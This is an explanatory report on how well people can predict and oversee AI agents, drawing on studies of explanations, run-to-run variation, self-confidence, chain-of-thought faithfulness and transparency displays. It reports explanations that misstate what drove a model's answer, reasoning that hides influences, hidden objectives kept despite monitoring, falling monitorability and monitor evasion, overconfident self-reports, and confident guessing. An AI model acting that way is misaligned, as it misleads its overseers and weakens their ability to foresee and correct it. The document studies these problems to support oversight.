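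Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but the effect was smaller than one might expect. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could do it well. That would explain why bids were low in general, but it explains less well why they fell by only 6 cents when the observed success rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

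### Predicting a model from its explanations

Unlike the game-playing programs, language models can explain their answers in plain English. To test whether these explanations help people predict a model's answers, researchers show an observer a question, the model's answer and its explanation. They then change details of the question and ask the observer to predict the new answer. If the explanation reveals what the original answer depended on, the observer should predict better with it than without it.

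Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task, for example, the model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the altered question changed one or two facts about the patient. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

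where $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. An observer who goes from 70 to 79 per cent has made 9 points of a possible 30, so the score is 0.3. Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the scores ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

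But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would carry on again.

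By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two language models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, didn't help observers. Further training made the explanations more specific and confident, but often wrong. These explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The paper suggests that different tasks may account for the disagreement with Mayne and colleagues.

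The observers in both tests were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same kind of task to 28 people. The participants predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a two-point gain could easily be chance. The rise in confidence may be partly due to practice, because the explanations came second.

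Participants' written reasons show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. When the alteration concerned something the explanation hadn't mentioned, participants had to guess, and they sometimes abandoned a correct answer because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

Hong and Roth also compared their participants with a language model given the same prediction task. The participants and the model agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent agreement. So although the gains Mayne and colleagues measured show that the explanations contain useful information, a human supervisor may not be able to use it.

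### The thin evidence on language-model agents

All these experiments involve a single answer, a single recommendation or a short game. Few studies test how well people forecast what a language-model agent will do as it works through a long task. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched an agent move around a simple grid and predicted its next five steps, but that agent followed a fixed script.

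*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) comes closer to real supervision. It reports on people using Operator and Manus, two commercial agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and found that the agents often didn't behave as users expected. Some users thought they had to lead the agent through a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others didn't understand when or why they had to take over from the agent. Many came to feel that everything depended on getting the first instruction right. The study was about usability and didn't collect forecasts, so it gives no accuracy rate to compare with those from the lunar-landing game.

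Supervisors of today's agents might do better or worse than the students in that game. An agent can take far more kinds of action than a spaceship with a few engines, and its work may last for hours. More capable agents also fail less often, so their supervisors have fewer failures to learn from. But a database administrator knows the task well and can read the agent's commands and often its plan. Researchers could settle part of this by adapting the landing experiment. They could pause a recording of a database migration halfway through, ask administrators whether the agent will have deleted the old tables ten minutes later, and compare the answers with what it did.

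### Confidence, practice and expertise

People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can predict an AI system, though they aren't always overconfident. On average, the students in the landing game estimated their score for predicting the network quite accurately, and slightly underestimated their score for predicting the human. Students who were better at landing the ship themselves thought they had predicted more landings correctly, by about 2 percentage points for every 10 points of landing skill, but their predictions were no more accurate. In Hong and Roth's test, explanations raised people's confidence but did little to improve their accuracy. Supervisors can't rely on asking the agent instead, because agents overestimate themselves too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent predicted success on 77 per cent of its tasks and succeeded on 22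 per cent.

Practice helped the assembly-line workers because they saw the result of every decision immediately and the failures followed a simple rule. Feedback alone isn't enough, as another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux shows. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The person solved 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The AI solved 66 per cent of both, so the best policy was to give it only the hard ones.

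After 60 rounds, 55 per cent of the participants chose that policy, and 34 per cent gave the AI everything. Their AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. In a second group, where the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 73 per cent chose the best policy and 15 per cent gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that making an AI seem human encourages people to predict its behaviour as they would a person's, and that they can be slow to stop doing so.

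Expertise in the task doesn't seem to solve the problem either, though the evidence is limited. Few students became good at the landing game (the average success rate was 10.5 per cent), so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Knowing how to do a job may even mislead a supervisor if the agent does it differently. An administrator who would never delete a table before checking the copy may not think to ask whether the agent will check first.

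Experience with a particular agent is a different kind of expertise and might be more useful for predicting what it will do, but none of these experiments followed people who had supervised the same agent for months. An administrator could collect some evidence by writing down before each run what they expect the agent to do and how sure they are, then checking the log the next morning.

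## Variation between runs and agents' forecasts of their own failures

An administrator who compares forecasts with logs can learn only about behaviour that stays the same from night to night. If the agent does the same task differently each time, some of its behaviour will remain unpredictable however long the record gets. The agent might compensate by warning the administrator when it is likely to fail, but only if it can tell when that is.

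### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

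In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

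The variation between runs comes from rounding and server traffic together. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch's size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the result determines which one the model outputs.

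Other customers' traffic is therefore a disturbance that the supervisor can't see. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that rents a model depends on the provider to make this change.

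Even with identical calculations, an agent's runs could differ because its surroundings change. For example, a web page may have new content, or another team's backup may slow the server.

Small differences can also build up over a long task, since each step starts from where the previous one ended. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its usual course at each step, 90 per cent of 10-step runs will follow that course to the end, but only 13 per cent of 200-step runs will. Many of these departures do not affect the outcome, because the agent may reach the same result by another route.

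### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web research, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests and changes records in a simulated database. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

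Their measure of outcome consistency starts from $p$, the share of a task's runs that succeed. The task's score is

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

and the model's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, only three scores are possible for each task.

| Successful runs out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails scores 1, because the measure is of how consistent the results are, not how good they are. Agents with the same success rate can therefore score differently. Two agents might each succeed on 60 per cent of their runs. If the first always solves the same six tasks out of ten, it scores 1. If the second succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, it scores 0.04. A supervisor can give the first agent only the tasks it solves, but cannot do this with the second, which fails some of its runs on every task.

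The score also measures how well one run predicts the next. Two runs of the same task have the same outcome with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals $(1+\text{score})/2$. If $p$ is 0.8, the two runs agree 68 per cent of the time. An administrator who predicts that tonight's run will have the same outcome as last month's will therefore be wrong about one night in three, whereas always predicting success would be right 80 per cent of the time.

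Using only five runs makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 for consistency on average instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues used two measures to compare an agent's path between runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and the second compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the database agent reads a table, copies it, checks the copy and deletes the original. On another night it reads, copies, deletes and then checks. Both runs contain the same actions, so they match perfectly on the first measure, but two of the four positions differ, so they score only 0.5 on the second. The administrator would care a great deal about that difference, because on the second night the agent deletes the original before confirming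 that the copy is good.

For time, money and other resources, the measure is $e^{-\text{CV}}$, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. If moving a database takes four hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, and time is the only resource counted, the CV is 0.5 and the score is about 0.61. If every run took the same time, the score would be 1.

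Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied much more. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA, and for most models it became less consistent as tasks got harder. A supervisor could therefore have a fair idea of which tools an agent will use, but not when it will use them or how much computing the job will need.

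Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. If that is right, a company that replaces its agent with a more capable one may get better results, but the steps the agent takes may vary more from run to run.

The researchers also combined consistency with two other scores into an overall measure of reliability. This measure rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. One of those two scores, robustness, measures how well an agent copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats. But on GAIA, several did markedly worse when the researchers reworded a task without changing its meaning, for example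 by adding typing errors and abbreviations.

This sensitivity to wording complicates feedforward control, because supervisors often act in advance by editing the instructions. The administrator's extra line about phone numbers may prevent that fault but also change how the agent handles something else. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test added warnings, so the size of this risk is unknown. Still, the risk is a reason to try the new wording on a copy first.

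The results come from two sets of tasks, each run with one software set-up. Models released since May 2026 may be more consistent, but many agents run at temperatures above zero, where their behaviour may vary more than it did in these tests.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A supervisor can prepare for a mistake that an agent makes every time. A mistake that comes and goes is harder to prepare for, even if it is no more frequent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by dividing a model's error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that differs between attempts:

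$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". In their coding experiments, they recorded which automated tests an agent's code passed on each attempt. Suppose the code passes a particular test on a share $p$ of attempts, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is then

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

where the first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Take two agents that each fail a fifth of the time. One always fails the same two tests out of ten, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other fails every test on a fifth of its attempts, and its error-incoherence is 0.8. An administrator could learn the first agent's weak points, much as the workers in the assembly-line game learned which objects their adviser got wrong. With the second agent there is nothing of that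 kind to learn.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, coding and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error-incoherence). Difficulty could explain part of this, since harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held within single tasks. When the researchers split the attempts at each coding task at the median number of actions, the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although both groups scored about equally well.

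Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Error-incoherence can also rise when an agent improves. If the second agent's pass rate on every test rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.95, yet it fails less often and its variance falls by more than two thirds. A higher share of random error therefore doesn't necessarily mean more surprises for the supervisor, but it does mean that the remaining failures are harder to attribute to anything the supervisor could look for in advance.

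Random errors tend to cancel out when averaged. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that averaging is impractical for many actions in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. The administrator could have the agent move five copies of the database and compare the results, but couldn't do the same with a command that deletes a live table.

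All the models in these experiments date from 2025. If the pattern still holds, an administrator can expect failures on a long overnight job to be less repeatable than failures on a short one, which makes last month's mistakes a less reliable guide for the long job.

### Confidence after the work is done

Rabanser and colleagues also scored each agent on what they call predictability, which differs from predictability to a supervisor. After an agent finished a task, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that its result was correct, and it could consult the full record of its work. The score is one minus the average of $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence as a fraction and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

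This score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence for tasks it succeeds on than for tasks it fails. The measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

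An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures, or the reverse, as two invented agents show. Each does 100 jobs and succeeds on 70. Agent A always states 70 per cent confidence, while agent B states 95 per cent for every success and 30 per cent for every failure.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 1 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 1 |
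| Combined score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the administrator find the failures. If the administrator has time to check 30 of each agent's jobs, they will find about nine failures among agent A's and all 30 among agent B's.

A supervisor with good records can also correct for poor calibration, just as they can correct a time estimate that is always two hours too low. But this doesn't help with agent A, because it gives every job the same rating.

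It is therefore unfortunate that the clear improvement has been in calibration rather than discrimination. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates much better than earlier models' did, especially among Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues report that it generally improved on τ-bench, but their detailed plots are less encouraging. In those plots, setting aside low-confidence results raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. τ-bench also has just 26 tasks, which is a small sample for this purpose.

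These scores measure an agent's knowledge of itself, whereas the lunar-landing experiment measured what people could foresee. An agent could rate its finished work with perfect accuracy while its supervisor had no idea beforehand how the work would turn out. Conversely, if an agent mishandles every table of phone numbers but is always confident, its ratings are useless, but an administrator who knows about the problem can predict every failure.

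The ratings also come too late to prevent what the agent has already done, but a supervisor can still use them to decide which results to check first or whether to hold back a later step. For example, the administrator could keep the old tables until somebody has checked every copy that the agent rated below 80 per cent. If the agent's ratings are as poor at separating successes from failures as those of many models were, the administrator should also check some of the copies with high ratings.

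### Confidence before and during the work

Feedforward control would require an agent to state its confidence before it starts, or at least before it does anything irreversible. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. On tasks with several steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Models trained to reason at length were no better than the others at predicting their success, and were sometimes worse.

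The same researchers had models decide whether to take on tasks when failure was penalized. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but often poor because those estimates were too optimistic. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their earlier failures, while others didn't. This is a reason not to leave the stopping threshold to the agent. Even if it applies the right threshold, an overly optimistic estimate will lead it to carry on when it should stop.

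Asking earlier may give better-calibrated answers as well as more time. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that agents' estimates were better calibrated before execution than after. Seeing a proposed solution didn't help the agents judge whether it was correct and may have made their calibration worse. The paper found that models' tendency to favour their own work doesn't explain their overconfidence.

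Measurements of an agent's confidence during a task can easily overstate how well it predicts failure in advance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) examines small Qwen2.5 agents in *ALFWorld*, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. Over all the steps of a run, the confidence of an untrained agent with 7 billion parameters seemed to separate successes from failures quite well, with a discrimination of 0.784 at temperature zero. But before its first action, the same agent stated exactly 50 per cent confidence on all 64 tasks, so its initial forecasts gave no warning of which tasks it would fail.

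The length of the runs may explain the difference. Successful and failed attempts differ systematically in length, so a score that falls with every step can seem to predict failure. The paper uses such a score as a comparison. Over whole runs, it can match or beat a real confidence signal, although it contains no information about the agent. Over the first three steps, its discrimination is close to 0.5. Supervisors should therefore judge the usefulness of an agent's warnings at the point where a decision is due, because a warning at step 40 may reflect only how long the run has lasted.

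### Guessing when a fact is missing

An agent can also give its supervisor notice of trouble by admitting that it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm, which compares AI models, calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

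In effect, this is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. In late 2026, the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, it was 59 and 55 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model can know a lot and still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know.

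The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 65 questions out of 100 right, a guess rate of 59 per cent means that it answered about 21 of the remaining 35 wrongly. A rate of 4 per cent means that it answered one or two wrongly and left the others incomplete or unanswered.

Guessing has decreased in at least one line of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on an earlier version of the questions fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so those figures aren't comparable with the November ones. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed part of the problem on ordinary grading, which penalises a wrong answer no more than a blank and so gives models a reason to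 attempt every question.

The firm also noted that attempts that might not work can be useful in other settings, such as coding. For an agent, this depends on whether somebody can undo the attempt. If the database agent doesn't know whether a column holds text or numbers, it can check, ask or guess. A guess in a test copy does little harm, but a guess on the live database may look the same in the log as a decision based on knowledge. The benchmark tests factual recall, so we can't tell from a low rate whether a model will also pause before a risky command. A company could test this by leaving a necessary fact out of a trial task to see what the agent does.

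### When a varied path matters

A supervisor might reasonably object that variation in the agent's path is harmless as long as the result is correct every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with several ways to solve a task may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they suggest that users who value this leave path consistency out of the overall score. Whether the path matters depends on what the supervisor intends to do.

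| What the administrator might do | Does it depend on the agent's path? |
|---|---|
| Tell staff that the database will be ready at eight | No, only on the result and the finishing time |
| Compare the finished copy with a separate backup | No, as long as the agent can't change the backup |
| Look in at two and stop the agent if a copy is faulty | Yes, the deletions must come after two |
| Let another team's report read the old tables at three | Yes, the tables must still exist |
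| Undo a half-finished move | Yes, the administrator must know which steps to reverse |
| Spot trouble from an unusual log | Yes, there must be a usual order to compare it with |

Someone who only receives the result can ignore most of this variation, but anyone who plans to step in during the run has to account for it because they must intervene before a particular action.

An agent can also reach the right result by a faulty process. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the person who made the booking, so no harm follows, but a stranger who guessed a reference could gain access the same way. A supervisor who looked only at outcomes would count the call as a success and have no reason to change anything.

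Stable outcomes may even be partly luck. Suppose the database agent makes a faulty copy on 5 per cent of nights, and on 20 per cent of nights it deletes the old tables before the administrator's check at two. On most nights with a faulty copy, the administrator catches the fault and has the agent copy the table again, so the records are correct by eight. If the faulty copies and early deletions are independent, both happen on 1 per cent of nights, and the data is lost. The chance of forty nights in a row without such a loss is about 67 per cent. An administrator with forty good results could easily conclude that the order of the steps doesn't matter, even though the check protected the data only on nights when the agent deleted the old tables after it.

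## Plans the supervisor cannot read or does not recognise

An agent that did the same thing every night could still surprise a supervisor who had never seen its plan, or who had read it but couldn't tell where it would lead. A plan is opaque when the supervisor can't see its content or the reasons for it, or can't read them in the time available. A plan is novel when it resembles nothing the supervisor knows, so they can see it but can't foresee its course.

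To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the database administrator could predict the result if given the agent's complete plan, its reasons and enough time to study them. If the agent plans to delete each old table after copying it, the administrator will notice at once that the three o'clock report will fail, so the plan was merely opaque. If the agent instead plans to rebuild the records from the old database's log of changes, replaying twenty years of edits in an order it has worked out itself, the administrator may understand every command and still not know whether the records will be right at eight.

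### What keeps a plan out of sight

A supervisor can't see everything that determines an agent's next step. When Summer Yue's agent condensed its record of earlier work, it lost her instruction to ask first, and a supervisor can't detect a change like that until the agent acts on it. Models can also have hidden objectives, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites research in which they kept them despite careful monitoring.

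A language model can also do part of its reasoning without writing it down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its model GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any written reasoning. Press reports attribute this to a "looped" design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

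Even when written reasoning exists, the provider may withhold it. Users of OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models see only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Providers withhold the full text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary may omit hesitations and changes of mind and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, the database agent might write that a column could hold text or numbers and that it will assume numbers. If the administrator reads only a summary stating that the agent has identified the column types, they won't know there is an assumption to check.

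Even a supervisor with the full text may not have time to read it. The models Young tested typically wrote between 827 and 3,818 tokens of reasoning for a single multiple-choice question. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need between three and twelve minutes to read that. If the database agent wrote even the smaller amount before each of 200 steps, the administrator would need more than eight hours to read it all, which is roughly the length of the job.

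### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the answer

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. This text is the closest thing a supervisor has to advance notice, but only if it reflects what actually drives the model's choice. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. If a model answers B without a hint but C when the prompt suggests C, the hint probably changed its answer, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a supervisor can't take detail as a sign that the reasoning is faithful.

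Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate depended a good deal on the type of hint and little on the model's size.

| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
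|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data labels give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The score depends heavily on that definition. A second scoring method, which accepted any passage that matched phrases about an expert's opinion, put acknowledgement of the professor hint at 97.3 per cent. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often presented their answer as based on something else.

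Chance also affects the lowest figure. A model can change its answer between two runs by chance, in which case it has no influence to acknowledge. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were also accidental, the true rate of acknowledgement there would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5. That is still poor, and this influence matters for supervision. An agent with notes from earlier nights may repeat last month's choice simply because it chose that before, and may give a different reason in its reasoning.

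By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An administrator who reads only the agent's closing message each morning therefore sees the least informative part of what it writes.

These experiments used planted hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. For example, it might agree both that table A is larger than table B and that B is larger than A. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not completely.

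### Reading reasons and judging them

True reasons help a reader only if the reader can judge them. Li and colleagues had three language models assess analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. Although the models were given the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and the correct answer, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. On one set of analyses, they chose the right label 42 per cent of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53 per cent. With a stricter marking scheme, they accepted almost none of the analyses.

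In one case, a model claimed that a program would overflow its memory because one command would copy more text than another had measured. The claim was false because both commands stop at the same character. All the AI judges accepted the argument, but two human reviewers rejected it. The humans agreed with each other moderately well across the cases, so the material contained enough information to judge the arguments. Today's best models may do better than these older judges, but a company that gives an AI monitor the eight hours of reading needs to test the monitor as well as the agent.

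Agents' reasoning may also be getting harder to read. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. In a report on one case of misbehaviour, OpenAI printed plain-language versions beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers couldn't have followed the original.

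According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This finding gives some reassurance about deliberate hiding, but it doesn't help an administrator whose agent does more of its work without writing anything.

### Displays that add reasons and projected outcomes

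Before language models were used as agents, military researchers studied what an operator gains from seeing more of a machine's plan. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which has three levels of information. The first covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions, and the second adds its reasons. The third adds projected future states, likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty about all of these, as Military Embedded Systems describes it.

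In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency on people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the agent's first plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the first plan would therefore have been right five times in eight.

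As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response time did not increase, although transparency had increased both in earlier research. Finding no extra workload in one simulation doesn't prove that there was none, but the result is encouraging.

The likely reason is that the participants had information the agent lacked. A database agent might plan to delete the old tables at midnight "because nothing reads them after that". An administrator who knows that a report reads them at three o'clock can correct the mistake immediately. Without the stated reason, the administrator would have to work out that the agent had made a false assumption.

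The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding information about uncertainty to a display did not raise trust any further, which is not a flaw if the uncertainty is real. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another interface built on the same model. When the display showed uncertainty, usability seemed to fall, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface.

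Mercado's participants also had an easier job than an overnight supervisor. They judged a complete proposal before anything had happened, and they could compare it with an alternative. Their agent's recommendations and errors were part of the experiment's design, whereas a language model writes its own reasons, with the failings that the hint experiments found. A company that used the same display for a language model agent would need to check whether the reasons it showed were true.

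### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. The rules are simple, and both players can see the whole board and want to win. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the experts watching.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was providing the English commentary. According to a forum post, *What was so great about move 37*, he put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, as if the move had been entered wrongly. The move resembled a familiar one called a shoulder hit but was farther from the edge than usual. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reports that some observers thought it must be a glitch.

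The next day Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". One of AlphaGo's programmers had looked into its records. The program had learned to estimate how likely each move was in human play, and Google put the chance of a human playing this one at 1 in 10,000. But AlphaGo also examined where moves might lead, and that search had made this move its first choice. Redmond had heard this explanation but said he still didn't really understand the mechanics.

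Redmond had difficulty with the move even though he could see every stone, knew the program's goal and had decades of experience, because in the games he knew, people didn't play there. He also thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game, but AlphaGo then built up an advantage almost before anyone noticed. The students in the lunar-landing experiment were in a similar position when they watched a network approach the pad from the side.

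Information about projected outcomes might have helped a little. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was high from about halfway through the game, when the commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. If Redmond had seen that estimate on a screen, he would have known the program's forecast of the result, but not its next move or whether the forecast was reliable.

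A strange move by a strong program is not necessarily a good one. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after Lee played a move that Google also put at 1 in 10,000, so what the program had learned from play could also prove inadequate. People remember move 37 because it worked. When it appeared, it was sensible to guess that someone had entered it incorrectly, and an administrator who sees an agent do something unheard of should also consider that the agent may be wrong.

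A supervisor could learn an agent's unfamiliar methods over time, provided the agent keeps using them. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost five games to AlphaGo in October 2015 and later said that playing it had taught him to see things he had missed before.

### Results that somebody can check first

A supervisor doesn't need to foresee a method if they can check its result before relying on it. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. An AI system may find a proof by a route that no mathematician expected, but if the checker accepts it, the theorem holds. Running the checker also has no effects in the world that anyone would have to undo.

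The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Similarly, in the database move, a program could correctly find that every new record matches the old one, but miss that the agent had also created an account with access to everything, because the program compared only the records.

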